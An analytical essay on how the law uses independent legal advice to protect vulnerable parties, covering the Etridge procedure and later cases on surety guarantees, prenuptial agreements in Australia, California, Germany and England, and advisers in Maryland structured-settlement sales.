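Nicholls called the required content of the meeting a "core minimum". The solicitor first explains that the meeting is being held so the lender can use it as evidence if the guarantor ever says she was pressured or didn't understand. The solicitor then explains the documents and what they could lead to, including the loss of her home and bankruptcy. They discuss how serious the risk is by going through the size of her liability, the lender's freedom to increase the loan without asking her, the value of the house, and whether the couple have anything else to repay the debt with. The solicitor tells her that the decision is hers alone, then asks whether she wants to go ahead or would like the solicitor to negotiate,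 perhaps for a lower limit on what she could owe.

The Law Society's *Undue influence*, guidance from the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, says that proper advice is likely to take several chargeable hours.

### Why the solicitor can't normally stop the deal

In 1998 the Court of Appeal had required more of solicitors. It said they must satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence, and consider whether they could sensibly advise her to enter the deal. If not, they should advise her against it. If she persisted, they should refuse to act and tell the bank they had refused. This came close to giving solicitors the power to approve or reject the transaction.

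The House of Lords rejected the idea that a solicitor should have to confirm that the wife was not acting under undue influence. Nicholls thought many wives would be "understandably outraged" by the questions a solicitor would have to ask about their marriages. The solicitor would rarely have the material to judge the answers, and the husband would have to pay for the extra hours. Like Fletcher Moulton in *Coomber*, Nicholls also believed adults are entitled to make unwise decisions. A solicitor who thinks the guarantee is a bad idea must tell the wife so and give reasons, but can't withhold the certificate to stop her if she still wants to sign. If it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging her, however, the solicitor should stop acting.

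Lord Bingham expected the procedure to remove nearly all the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. That seems about right, since an hour with a solicitor who had the bank's figures would have shown Mrs O'Brien that the £60,000 limit did not exist, but would do much less for a wife who is frightened of her husband.

### Why the solicitor may also act for the husband or the bank

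Under Etridge, a solicitor may advise the wife while also acting for her husband or the bank, as long as this is in her interests and creates no conflict. Acas is stricter and rules out any adviser who acts for the employer.

Lord Nicholls accepted that there was a good case against letting the husband's solicitor also advise the wife. She may not speak freely to him, and he may give her interests less weight without realising it. Most people would also assume that an independent adviser is not working for the person who might be applying the pressure. But a second solicitor often adds a good deal to the cost, and some wives would rather see someone they know. A solicitor who has known the couple for years may also advise her better than a stranger. Lord Nicholls found the arguments for allowing the arrangement stronger, mainly because a solicitor who agrees to advise the wife owes the duties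 of that role to her alone, and must withdraw if other loyalties interfere.

This relies on the solicitor to notice a bias that Nicholls himself said might be unconscious. There was also evidence that a stricter rule was workable. National Westminster, one of the banks in the appeals, had an internal instruction sheet that its manager had known since 1988. Under it, the borrower's solicitor could not also advise the guarantor, although another partner in the same law firm could. Lord Hobhouse cited the sheet to show that Nicholls's demands on banks were reasonable, but it also suggests that Nicholls could have demanded more.

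### Waller-Edwards: a joint loan that partly repaid one partner's debts

The procedure applies to sureties but not normally to joint borrowers. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, which the Lords decided alongside *O'Brien*, a husband pressured his wife into a joint remortgage. He told the lender the money was for a second home but spent it on shares. Mrs Pitt proved undue influence but lost to the lender, because a couple borrowing together for a second home looked ordinary.

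That left open how to treat loans that were partly joint and partly for one person, which the UK Supreme Court settled in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). When Catherine Waller-Edwards began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in late 2011, she owned a mortgage-free house worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings and a pension of £7,000 a year. He persuaded her to exchange the house and savings for a house he was still building. In 2013 they remortgaged the new house for £384,000. The same solicitor acted for both of them and the bank.

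The bank understood that £233,000 would pay off an existing mortgage and £100,000 would help to buy the couple a home. It required Bishop to clear the £25,000 he owed on his car and the £14,500 on his credit card. In fact, £142,000 went to his former wife as a divorce payment. The relationship ended soon afterwards and he moved out. Waller-Edwards could not afford the repayments, and in 2021 the bank went to court to take the house.

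The trial judge found that she had entered the whole series of transactions under Bishop's undue influence, but she still lost at trial and in two appeals. The courts considered the loan as a whole and decided, "as a matter of fact and degree", that it was joint borrowing. As far as the bank knew, only £39,500 of it, about 10%, was for his debts.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Simler held that a lender is on inquiry whenever a "more than de minimis" (more than trivial) part of a non-commercial joint loan goes to pay one borrower's debts. She said £39,500 was plainly more than trivial. Once on inquiry, the lender must treat the loan as a guarantee and follow the *Etridge* procedure.

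Her main argument was that a lender must take all the steps if it is on inquiry and none if it is not. Since there are no intermediate precautions for intermediate risks, it makes little sense to have bank staff estimate the risk case by case. She added that the guarantee part of a loan is no safer because a joint loan comes with it. The Court of Appeal had wondered how a bank could know whether a woman also benefited from her partner's car or credit card. Simler thought the question should instead be whether the woman has become liable, for nothing in return, for a debt that was not hers, which the lender can see from the application.

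The bank objected that the new test would burden lenders and borrowers, and that lenders had worked with the looser one for over twenty years. It produced no evidence for either claim, and no other bank asked to join the case. The new test will lead to some arguments about which percentages are trivial, which the Court of Appeal had feared would be endless, but a test of "fact and degree" would lead to far more.

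In its briefing *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, the law firm Linklaters says the decision will increase the burden on high-street banks. One Savings Bank said the case arose from "a very particular set of facts", according to Mortgage Soup's *Supreme Court rules against OSB over possible undue influence in mortgage case*. The justices left it to the parties, or if necessary the county court, to decide what should happen to the mortgage.

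The new test still depends entirely on what the lender knows. The £142,000 for Bishop's former wife was by far the largest sum that went to his own purposes, but it could not help Waller-Edwards because he had hidden it from the bank. The bank's underwriter testified that the bank would have required her to take independent advice if it had known. She won because the bank did know that the loan would also pay off a car loan and a credit card bill. Wilberforce Chambers, a set of barristers, points out that the new rule would have protected Mrs Pitt if her husband's loan had also cleared some of his card debts. A husband who asks for a joint loan, lies about its purpose and has no debts to declare can still get the loan without the lender having to make sure his wife sees a solicitor.

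### Later cases, and what counts as a reasonable step

*Jewkes v Watson*, later in 2025, was apparently the first English decision to apply the new test. According to Wilberforce Chambers, the court set aside a deed that transferred a father's debts to his children, because the deed was so like a guarantee that the lender should have been alert to undue influence.

*Excel-A-Rate Business Services Ltd v Blaney* (2025), decided by the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland, concerned a wife who guaranteed the debts of her husband's restaurant company. He owned all the shares, and she was a director. Between November 2017 and November 2018 she signed ten guarantees and a deed that put her interest in the family home behind the lender's. The trial judge found that she was "in thrall" to her husband. Two of the three appeal judges concluded that undue influence lay behind all eleven documents and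 that the lender had been on inquiry every time, but they still let it enforce eight of them.

| Document | What the lender did or received | Majority's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees 1–4 and the deed | A solicitor's confirmation that she had received advice | Enforceable |
| Guarantees 5 and 6 | It wrote advising her to see a lawyer, and she declared that she had | Enforceable |
| Guarantee 9 | It wrote advising her to see a lawyer, and she declared that she had not | Enforceable |
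| Guarantees 7, 8 and 10 | No letter and no certificate | Not enforceable |

Mrs Justice McBride, writing for the majority, held that a certificate is only one way for a lender to show that it acted reasonably. By the time of guarantees 5, 6 and 9, a solicitor had advised Mrs Blaney twice within the previous eight months. The new guarantees were similar, and the lender had sent her their terms. McBride thought it would be unreasonable to require a new certificate for every loan in a series. Lord Justice McCloskey dissented on these three guarantees in the companion judgment, *Robert Bunting and Excel-A-Rate Business Services Limited and Eamon Blaney* (2025), from the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland.

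His conclusion seems the better one, at least on guarantee 9. A wife who is dominated by her husband is likely to tick the box saying that she has not taken advice. Advice also goes out of date. Nicholls wanted the solicitor to discuss how much the husband owed at the time and what else the couple could repay it with, and both can change a good deal in eight months while a restaurant is borrowing heavily. McBride relied on passages in which Lord Scott, another of the *Etridge* judges, described the aim as making sure that the wife understands. Hobhouse had expressly disagreed with Scott, because a wife can understand a guarantee and still not sign it freely.

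According to McBride, a judge may examine the quality of the advice when deciding whether the wife acted freely, but not when deciding whether the lender did enough, unless the lender knew or should have known that something was wrong. If a solicitor rushes through the documents in ten minutes and signs the certificate, the wife can use the rushed meeting as evidence that she never escaped her husband's influence, but the lender can still rely on the certificate to take the house.

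### What solicitors said about the advice they give

How much this matters depends on how often the advice is poor. Rowan's doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, *Commerce over Care* (2021), was the first study of how solicitors have advised sureties since *Etridge*. She interviewed 28 solicitors who had given this advice, defended sureties against repossession, or both, and recruited them partly through a survey and an intermediary. She asked ordinary questions and also used invented scenarios. In one the client was crying, and in another she was clearly vulnerable.

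Rowan found a "significant and concerning gap" between the advice that Nicholls described and the advice that solicitors give. The surety usually does not choose the solicitor, although the second step of the procedure depends on her doing so. Rowan also examined referrals as one possible source of conflict between a solicitor's interests and the client's. A solicitor who gets this work through referrals has a reason not to become known for talking clients out of loans.

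Another scenario concerned the financial information the lender is supposed to send. Without it, a solicitor can explain what a guarantee is but can't tell the client how likely she is to have to pay. Nicholls instructed solicitors to refuse the certificate until the information arrives, which takes some firmness when a loan is waiting to complete.

Most of Rowan's interviewees gave what she calls "tick-box" advice and treated the meeting as a stage in getting the loan through. She offers several explanations. Some solicitors advised sureties as they would a commercial client, perhaps because they rarely did this work, and Rowan knew of nobody who specialised in it. Others put their own interests first, including their worries about being sued. Solicitors also disagreed about what the advice had to contain, twenty years after the House of Lords had set it out.

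Twenty-eight interviews can't show how common this is, especially without a random sample. Rowan interviewed solicitors but not sureties or lenders, and relied on the solicitors' own accounts of their meetings. Those who defend people against repossession mostly see the cases that went wrong. But solicitors have good reason to make their own work sound thorough, so it matters that most of them described something close to box-ticking.

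### Whether the certificate mainly protects the lender

Rowan concludes that *Etridge* has done more for lenders than for sureties. Hobhouse had similarly criticised the banks' earlier practice of treating a solicitor's letter as proof of free consent, which he called a "fiction". He also quoted a lecture by Sir Peter Millett, who thought that letting banks assume a wife had received adequate advice meant accepting something "which the bank almost always knows to be false".

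Lenders behave as though the certificate is valuable to them. A later article by Rowan, which the UK Supreme Court quoted, reported that many banks demand legal advice even for commercial guarantors, although the Lords had said they need not. The procedure also puts the risk of bad advice on the wife. Nicholls held that the solicitor is not the bank's agent, even if the bank asked for the advice, and that any failings are a matter between her and the solicitor. If the advice is bad, she is still bound by the guarantee but can sue the solicitor.

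A surety's right to sue her solicitor may be of little use. One of the eight *Etridge* appeals came from a firm of solicitors whose client, Mrs Kenyon-Brown, had signed an unlimited guarantee for her husband and mortgaged a cottage they owned together. She lost in the House of Lords. She had to prove negligence, but she couldn't say clearly enough what the solicitor had or hadn't told her, and the solicitor had a written note of the meeting. Lord Hobhouse added that nobody had shown that better advice would have made any difference. To escape the guarantee, a surety argues that her husband's influence was too strong to resist, but to win damages she may have to argue that an hour of good advice would have overcome it. Rowan found that sureties struggle both to defend repossession claims and to sue the solicitors who advised them.

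The judges started from the importance of the family home as security for small-business loans. In 2001, businesses with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of British firms and provided nearly a third of jobs. Banks were by far their largest source of outside finance, and for many couples the house was the only substantial security they could offer. Nicholls said banks would not lend against a jointly owned house if the wife's signature might turn out to be worthless. This would also hurt the wives who wanted to support the business, whom he presumed to be the large majority. Bingham therefore wanted requirements that were "clear, simple and practically operable", so that a lender could know in advance that it had done enough.

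A stronger point in the lenders' favour is that, before *O'Brien*, a wife had no defence against a lender that did not know what her husband had done. The certificate limits a right that the same line of cases created, and lenders take notice of the wife because they want the certificate. Lenders that skipped the steps have lost in court. Waller-Edwards won on this point, and Mrs Blaney escaped the three guarantees for which the lender had taken none of them.

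Even so, the procedure protects the lender better than the wife. A certificate protects a lender that has no reason to doubt it, even if the wife was badly advised or wasn't free to act on the advice. Making lenders answer for every bad solicitor would probably go too far, since Nicholls was right that they can't listen in on a confidential meeting. But they could pay more attention to what they can see, such as the terms of the guarantee. Hobhouse noted that the guarantees in the *Etridge* appeals had no upper limit, and that any competent adviser would tell a private client to insist on one. A bank that receives an unlimited guarantee from a wife should therefore question whether she was properly advised, even if it has a certificate.

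## Prenuptial agreements: separate lawyers in England, California and Australia

When a couple divorce, a judge can usually divide their property and order one of them to support the other. A prenuptial agreement, signed before the wedding, replaces some or all of what the judge would decide with terms the couple choose in advance. A postnuptial agreement does the same but is signed after the wedding. The partner with less money normally gives up more, and can't know how much when signing, because a court's award would depend on how long the marriage lasts, whether there are children and who stops work to look after them.

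The richer partner has more to protect and often has a lawyer's draft ready. Sharon Thompson, a law professor at Cardiff, told the Australian Law Reform Commission (2019) that one partner usually wants the agreement more than the other, and that such agreements tend to result from unequal bargaining power. The pressure is also personal. When a wife guarantees a business loan, her husband may press her to sign, but the bank relies on her signature. With a prenuptial agreement, the man pressing her to sign is the one who stands to benefit, and she is about to marry him. If she negotiates, she has to talk about divorce just before the wedding, and if she refuses, there may be no wedding. Thompson also points out in *Feminist Relational Contract Theory* that power within a relationship often shifts over time, so someone who signed as an equal may be far more dependent by the time the agreement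 matters.

### Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy

A separate lawyer can explain the terms of a prenuptial agreement, but it is less clear what the lawyer can do about other problems. The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) is a good test because the lawyer's advice was excellent.

Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy (both pseudonyms) met in 2006 on a website for potential brides. She was 36, came from Eastern Europe and had no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old property developer in Australia, worth between $18 million and $24 million, with three adult children. He told her early on that he was keeping his money for his children, and that she would "have to sign paper" before he married her. She moved into his penthouse in February 2007.

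Mr Kennedy and Ms Thorne set their wedding for 30 September. He instructed a solicitor to draft the agreement on 8 August, but he told her around 19 September that they were going to see solicitors and that he would not marry her unless she signed. The next day he took her to Ms Harrison, an independent solicitor and accredited specialist in family law, and waited outside in the car. Ms Thorne first learned what was in the agreement at that meeting. By then she had her dress, the guests had their invitations, and Mr Kennedy had flown her parents and sister to Australia.

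Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years. If they separated later without children, she would get a single payment of $50,000, which Ms Harrison called "piteously small". If Mr Kennedy died while they were still together, she would get more, including a home worth up to about $1.5 million. Ms Harrison advised, first in writing and then orally, that the agreement protected only Mr Kennedy and that Ms Thorne should not sign it. She also said she feared her client was signing only to save the wedding. Ms Thorne understood her to mean that this was the worst agreement Ms Harrison had ever seen.

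Ms Harrison obtained two minor changes, both about what would happen if Mr Kennedy died. Ms Thorne signed the agreement four days before the wedding. In November she signed a nearly identical second agreement, as the first one required, and again ignored Ms Harrison's advice. Mr Kennedy telephoned during her meeting with Ms Harrison about the second agreement to ask how much longer she would be.

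Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy separated in 2011. In April 2012 she asked a court to set aside both agreements and award her $1.1 million in property and $104,000 in maintenance, roughly 24 times what the agreements gave her. Mr Kennedy died during the trial, and two of his children continued the case as his executors.

### Why the agreements failed despite the advice

Ms Harrison did nearly everything that judges since *Inche Noriah* have wanted from an adviser. She knew the terms and her client's circumstances, and her advice was accurate. She also recommended against signing, rather than only explaining the terms, but her client still signed twice.

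The trial judge set the agreements aside for duress because Ms Thorne was powerless to do anything but sign. She depended on Mr Kennedy for everything, she had no permanent right to stay in Australia, and she hoped to have a child with him. Without the relationship she would have had "no job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". An appeal court disagreed, reasoning that duress requires an unlawful threat and that a man may lawfully refuse to marry. It also thought the terms were fair, since she had always known the money was for his children and cared only about what she would receive if he died.

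All seven judges of the High Court of Australia found for Ms Thorne, though for different reasons. Five of them found undue influence, which doesn't require the pressure to be unlawful. They said engagements today vary too much to presume such influence in all of them, so they relied on the evidence about this couple. They accepted that some imbalance is normal in a prenuptial agreement, but found these terms grossly unreasonable even by that standard. The advice Ms Thorne received helped her case on this point, because she had understood a specialist to say that the agreement was the worst the specialist had ever seen, and the judges treated her signing it anyway as a sign that she had not chosen freely.

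The five also found unconscionable conduct, which means knowingly exploiting someone who is in no position to judge their own interests. Mr Kennedy had created much of her disadvantage. He had brought her and her family to Australia, left the agreement until the last fortnight, and delivered his ultimatum without offering to help them get home.

Justice Gordon agreed that there was unconscionable conduct but not that there was undue influence. In her view, Ms Thorne could still judge her options, however bad they were, because she understood the advice, wanted to marry, and knew she could do so only by signing. Justice Nettle, who also relied on unconscionable conduct, thought the case would probably have gone differently if Mr Kennedy had spelled out his conditions at the start of the relationship. She could then have refused before giving up her life abroad.

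Gordon's account of the decision to marry seems more accurate, since even a clear-headed person in Ms Thorne's position might have signed. But the majority's view fits better with the fact that Ms Thorne never considered that Mr Kennedy might leave, although Ms Harrison had explained what would happen if he did. Miss Allcard had similarly never imagined leaving the convent. Advice about a risk does little to help clients like these, who can't take the risk seriously.

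If the purpose of the advice was to stop a bad agreement, it failed both times. Ms Harrison could not give her client a visa or a home, and a better explanation would not have helped. Her advice was valuable only years later, as evidence. If she had written a bland letter saying that the terms were one-sided but that the decision was the client's, Mr Kennedy's executors would have had a stronger case.

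This gives a rich partner an incentive to find the other side a lawyer who won't object strongly, but also an incentive to improve the terms until even a blunt lawyer stops objecting. The rule ought to encourage the second. Although the evidence supported her, Ms Thorne litigated for more than five years, and the High Court then sent her claim for money back to a lower court.

Mr Kennedy knew about the pressure because he was applying it. That makes it less unfair that someone can ignore a clear warning, have the wedding and later escape the agreement. A fiancé in his position can't claim ignorance of what happened at home, as a bank with an *Etridge* certificate can.

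### Four approaches to requiring a lawyer

The lawyer's role differs between Australia, California, England and a uniform act drafted for American states. The table also includes the scheme that the British government proposed in June 2026.

| Rules | Does each partner need a lawyer? | Time limit | If one partner had no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | None in section 90G | Not binding, unless a court finds that unjust |
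| California | Yes, or a separate written waiver | Seven days between the final draft and signing | Property terms can stand after a valid waiver, but spousal support terms can't be enforced against that partner |
| US uniform act, 2012 | Only access to one | Reasonable time to find a lawyer and consider the advice | Can be enforced if that partner had access and the agreement explained the rights at stake |
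| England now | No | None | One factor in deciding whether to uphold the agreement |
| England, proposed | Yes, with no waiver | No signing in the 28 days before the wedding | Does not qualify as binding |

Australia has the strictest rule now in force. Under section 90G of the *Family Law Act 1975*, a lawyer must advise each partner about the agreement's effect on their rights and its "advantages and disadvantages". This goes further than the minimum advice a solicitor must give under *Etridge*, or the advice on "terms and effect" that a British worker receives before settling a claim. The lawyer still need not say whether to sign. The lawyer then gives the client a signed certificate of advice, and the other partner gets a copy.

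A requirement like this also gives either partner a way out of a deal they regret. In *Dragomirov* (2024), described by the law firm Etheringtons, a husband argued that the legal advice his wife received was inadequate because her lawyer had not compared the agreement with what a court might award her. The appeal court agreed that the advice fell short but let the agreement stand under section 90G, which allows a court to uphold a defective agreement if it would be unjust not to. Without that power, the husband could have escaped the agreement because his wife had been poorly advised.

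California's rule grew out of a case about the baseball player Barry Bonds. His fiancée, Sun, signed an agreement the day before their wedding in 1988, giving up any share of his future earnings. Only Bonds had lawyers. In 2000 the California Supreme Court upheld the finding that she had signed voluntarily, and treated her lack of a lawyer as only one factor. The legislature responded with a stricter test, which took effect in 2002.

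Under Public.Law's *Family Code section 1615*, a court must treat a prenuptial agreement as involuntary unless the partner resisting it had an independent lawyer, or waived that right in a separate document after being advised to get one. That advice must come at least seven days before signing. A partner without a lawyer must also receive a written explanation of the rights they are giving up, in a language they know well. Terms on spousal support after divorce face a stricter rule. According to Purpose Driven Lawyers' *CA Family Code 1612 and 1615* (2018), they can't be enforced against someone who signed without a lawyer, even if that person waived the right to one. Even if the person had a lawyer, a court can reject a support term that would be unconscionable by the time of the divorce.

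The seven-day wait between the final draft and signing now applies whether or not the partner has a lawyer, under an amendment in LegiScan's *Bill Text* that covers agreements signed since 2020. Justia's *Marriage of Clarke & Akel* describes a man who hired a lawyer for his fiancée and represented himself. The lawyer sent out a revised draft on 5 March stating that both partners had had more than seven days to review it, and they signed a final version the next day. She later tried to enforce the agreement against him, but the court refused.

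The same rule would have invalidated Ms Thorne's first agreement, because she signed it six days after first seeing the terms. But Mr Kennedy could have complied by waiting until 28 September, two days before the wedding. A week gives a client time to think about advice, but Ms Thorne already understood the advice she was given.

The Uniform Premarital and Marital Agreements Act of 2012 is a model law that few American states have adopted. It requires that each partner had a real chance to consult a lawyer, but neither has to consult one. If only one partner has a lawyer, the other must be able to afford one, or the first must offer to pay for one. Only this rule, among those covered here, deals directly with the cost of the weaker partner's lawyer. It would not have helped Ms Thorne, because she already had enough access to a lawyer.

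In England the leading case is *Radmacher v Granatino* (2010). Thomas, in *Should nuptial agreements be made available to all?*, explains that a court gives appropriate weight to an agreement if both partners entered it freely and it is still fair when they divorce. Mr Granatino, a French banker, had signed away his financial claims against his future wife, a German heiress, without a lawyer of his own or any details of her wealth. The UK Supreme Court held him largely to the agreement because he had understood what he was giving up and more advice would have made no difference.

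That is a sensible way to treat a banker, and it avoids making people pay for advice they don't need, which is the main objection to requiring it. But nobody can be sure when they sign whether a judge will later decide that they needed a lawyer, and a couple may have to go through an expensive divorce case to find out.

### One notary for both partners in Germany

Mr Granatino did see a notary, because the couple signed in Germany, where a notary must record a marriage contract, normally with both partners present. German notaries are trained lawyers who hold public office and must be neutral. They find out what the couple want, explain the legal consequences, and must take care that an inexperienced partner is not put at a disadvantage.

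Using one notary is simpler than using two lawyers, and neither partner has a lawyer whose job is to oppose the other. But a neutral notary would find it hard to write a letter like Ms Harrison's, which urged one partner to reject an agreement that the other badly wanted. The weaker partner is also not guaranteed a private meeting with the notary, which *Etridge* requires between a wife and her solicitor.

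German courts make up for some of this by reviewing the terms. In 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a pregnant woman whose partner would marry her only if she gave up important financial claims. It held that courts must step in when a marriage contract burdens one partner heavily and reflects the other's dominance. Since 2004, judges have first asked whether the contract was so unfair when the couple signed it that it is void. If it wasn't, they ask whether it would be unfair to rely on it now, given how the marriage turned out. They give the strongest protection to support for a parent caring for children, and much less to the division of property.

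The second question deals with uncertainty that no adviser can remove. A lawyer or notary can warn a couple that one of them might give up work to raise a disabled child, but can't tell them whether it will happen.

### Where English reform stands

In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a draft bill for "qualifying nuptial agreements". These would bind a court if the couple met certain conditions, including legal advice for each of them. Parliament did not enact the bill.

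The Ministry of Justice's *A fairer end to relationships* (2026) revived the idea in a consultation that ran from 5 June to 14 August. Thompson sets out the conditions in *A Fairer End?* (2026). The agreement must be a valid contract, free of undue influence, and the partners must make it by deed after exchanging information about their finances. They can't give up their right to that information or to legal advice. As in *Etridge*, the lawyer has a duty to inform, which here means making sure that the client understands the agreement's legal effect.

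The conditions are close to those of 2014, but couples could agree to more. The Law Commission would not have let anyone contract out of "needs", meaning the housing, income and other provision a court would normally consider necessary. The government would protect basic needs but let couples exclude what it calls discretionary ones, such as expensive cars and designer clothes.

Thompson objects that the proposals would weaken the poorer partner in negotiations. At present the richer partner has a reason to offer decent terms, because a judge may disregard an agreement that leaves the other's needs unmet. Limiting judges' power to reopen agreements would weaken that reason. This seems right. Lawyers would also be able to warn less often that a court probably won't uphold an agreement, which is one of the most useful things they can say in a negotiation.

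The 28-day rule fits Ms Thorne's problem better than California's seven-day rule, because it counts back from the wedding. Mr Kennedy would have needed her signature by the start of September, more than two weeks before he gave her the ultimatum. But the rule would not have given her a visa or somewhere else to live, and the second agreement, signed after the wedding, would easily have met the time limit.

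Another proposal in the consultation may do more about ultimatums. It would give some unmarried couples financial rights when they separate. Thompson argues that a woman who has lived with her partner for years would then have less to lose by refusing to sign. Advice can't improve her alternatives in this way. But someone like Ms Thorne, who had lived with Mr Kennedy for about seven months, might well not qualify.

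None of this is law yet. On 2 September, after the consultation had closed, the law firm Irwin Mitchell still wrote in *A fairer end to relationships* (2026) that the changes could be about to happen. *Radmacher* applies until Parliament passes a statute.

### How often agreements fail, and who pays for the advice

There is very little evidence on whether any of these rules work. Inner Temple Library's *Unreported nuptial agreements in England and Wales* (2025), a summary of research by Thompson, notes that there are no data on how courts apply the English rules, or whether they apply them at all, outside "big money" cases. No figures show how often agreements in Australia or California fail because someone lacked advice. Reported judgments can't provide these figures because they leave out couples who settle and people who give up once they see what they signed.

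Legal Futures' *Budget nuptial agreements "should provoke alarm"* lists several English packages that Thompson found online. One cost £1,380 and included an hour of advice and a certificate. Another firm charged £849 for an agreement and offered to arrange advice for the customer's fiancée for £399 plus VAT. In California, Terms.Law's *California Prenuptial Agreements* advertises an independent review for $1,500, with a written recommendation on whether to sign.

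An hour is a short time for this work. The Law Society expects advice on a guarantee to take several hours, and a guarantee concerns a known debt. To show a client what she is giving up, a lawyer needs to understand both partners' finances and estimate what a court might award after five, ten or twenty years of marriage. The lawyer may also be sued for mistakes long afterwards. In *R Lawyers v Mr Daily*, an Australian case published by Hearsay, the judges allowed a negligence claim over a financial agreement to proceed because the client had suffered no loss until he separated. Lawyers who take that risk seriously will probably charge more than £399 or turn the work down.

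Nobody seems to have collected data on who pays the weaker partner's lawyer. The £399 offer is aimed at the partner buying the agreement, and the man in *Clarke & Akel* hired his fiancée's lawyer. The University of Melbourne's *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements* says Mr Kennedy arranged for Ms Thorne to see Ms Harrison, although the High Court judges did not record who paid Ms Harrison. She still told Ms Thorne to reject the agreement, so a lawyer can be independent even when the other partner finds her. But Ms Harrison was a specialist who gave advice on at least three occasions, and a fiancé who wants a signature can now look for a lawyer who will give the advice in an hour.

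## Selling injury settlements in Maryland: an adviser chosen and paid by the buyer

Charles Smith, a lawyer in Maryland, recalled that he usually spent five or ten minutes on the telephone with a client before writing a letter to confirm that he had advised them about selling their injury compensation. The buyer, a company called Access Funding, had sent him the client.

### What the sellers owned and what the buyer paid

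An injured person who wins or settles a claim can take the compensation as a structured settlement, which is paid in instalments, often over decades. An insurance company usually makes the payments. The arrangement suits people with permanent injuries and people who would struggle to manage a large sum. In Baltimore, many recipients were young people who had been poisoned by lead paint as children, which often left them with cognitive impairments.

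Some companies buy these payments for a smaller lump sum, which appeals to people who need cash immediately. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, 49 states have laws requiring a court to approve such a sale.

The price of a settlement depends on the discount rate, the annual rate at which a buyer marks down money that will arrive later. At 6%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $56 today, and at 16% it is worth about $23. Investors accept a low rate on structured settlements because a large insurer is very unlikely to default. In the complaint that opened Maryland's 2016 lawsuit, *Office of the Attorney General, Consumer Protection Division v. Access Funding, LLC*, state lawyers calculated that Access Funding bought payments from Marylanders at an average discount rate of about 16% and resold them to investors at 5% to 7%. In July 2014, for example,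 an 18-year-old called S.K. gave up $300 a month for 20 years, $72,000 in all. Access Funding paid him $12,116 and simultaneously resold the payments for $39,116.

Maryland had passed a law in 2000 to protect people like S.K. Before a sale, the seller had to receive "independent professional advice" on its legal, tax and financial implications from a lawyer, accountant, actuary or other licensed professional. A judge then had to approve the sale, after finding that it was necessary, reasonable or appropriate and not expected to cause the seller or their dependants undue hardship. Buyers also had a tax reason to go to court, since federal law imposes a 40% tax on a purchase that no judge has found to be in the seller's best interest.

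### What the state and the CFPB alleged

The state's lawyers identified 158 sales to Access Funding that Maryland judges had approved between 2013 and 2015. Most of the 100 sellers were aged 18 to 26. At least 70% of the company's Maryland deals were with victims of lead poisoning. The payments sold were worth about $24.5 million at the time, calculated at the low discount rate that the law prescribes, and the sellers received at most $7.5 million for them.

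Access Funding named Smith as the independent adviser in 155 of the 158 sales. According to the state, he was a lifelong friend of Raffi Boghosian, the company's chief operating officer, and a business partner of Anuj Sud, the lawyer who filed its court petitions. When one client told Smith she wanted to cancel, he allegedly told the sales team and suggested they call her. Mary Alice Rose, who had sold payments then worth $337,855 for $62,636, sued Smith in 2015, saying that she was functionally illiterate and that he had given her no advice.

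The CFPB brought its own case in November 2016. Its *Amended Complaint* (2017) alleged that Access Funding sometimes sent a seller a prepaid mobile phone so that Smith could reach them, and that salespeople sometimes stayed on the line. Smith read out the terms and asked whether the seller understood. The CFPB claimed that he never advised anyone to refuse a sale, ask for more money or sell fewer payments. It first alleged that he was paid $200 a transaction (Roth, 2017, *Attorney, structured settlement buyers fend off most of CFPB suit*), but alleged in the amended complaint that Access Funding paid him $250 a letter directly.

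### What the witnesses said under oath

Smith and the company disputed much of this. Judge Ellen Hollander of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland set out both sides' evidence in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Access Funding, LLC, et al* (2021). Smith testified that he went through the disclosure statement with each client point by point, and that the client owed him a flat $250 even if the sale fell through. If the sale went ahead, the fee came out of the client's lump sum. He said most of his clients had sold payments before. Salespeople said they had offered sellers a choice of advisers, and executives said an outside lawyer had approved using Smith.

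Other evidence made Smith look less independent. Boghosian emailed him about what to write in his letters and called him "an extension of our internal team" in a message to a colleague. Some sellers signed a form confirming they had received advice two to eight days before the date Smith said he gave it.

Smith also testified that he didn't consider whether a sale was in the client's best interest, because he didn't think the law required it. He may have been right about the law, which required advice on the implications of a sale. A lawyer can explain those without recommending anything. But he usually knew nothing about his clients' income or debts and did not ask. He said he would not necessarily know if a client had a cognitive impairment, and explaining a sale is of little use without checking whether the client can follow the explanation.

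The evidence about cash advances was more mixed. In all but 17 of its 160 or so completed Maryland deals, Access Funding paid the seller an advance before a judge had approved the sale. The CFPB said the advances left sellers believing they had to complete the sale, and one seller testified that the company had told him he would have to repay the money if he backed out. But at least some people evidently knew they could back out. Boghosian answered that in 521 other cases people had taken an advance and then not completed the sale, and that the company never recovered the money.

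### Whether bad legal advice was the regulator's business

Congress does not let the CFPB police lawyers for practising law within a lawyer–client relationship, so in September 2017 Judge Frederick Motz dismissed the four claims that depended on Smith's conduct. The CFPB had complained that Smith's advice was perfunctory, but Motz replied that "Bad legal advice is still legal advice" (Roth). The ruling also protected the company and its executives, because they could not be liable for helping Smith break a law that did not apply to him.

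The CFPB then alleged instead that the sellers had never been Smith's clients, since they didn't know he was a lawyer and had never asked him to act for them. Hollander, who took over the case when Motz retired, let this claim proceed. By 2021 the CFPB had evidence from only five of at least 100 sellers, and Hollander excluded one seller's evidence because the defendants had not had a fair chance to cross-examine him. Two of the remaining four could not remember speaking to Smith, and the other two said they never had. Smith argued that if they were right, he had provided them with no service for the CFPB to regulate. But he had signed letters saying that he advised all of them. Hollander left the question to a jury, but the parties settled before one could decide it.

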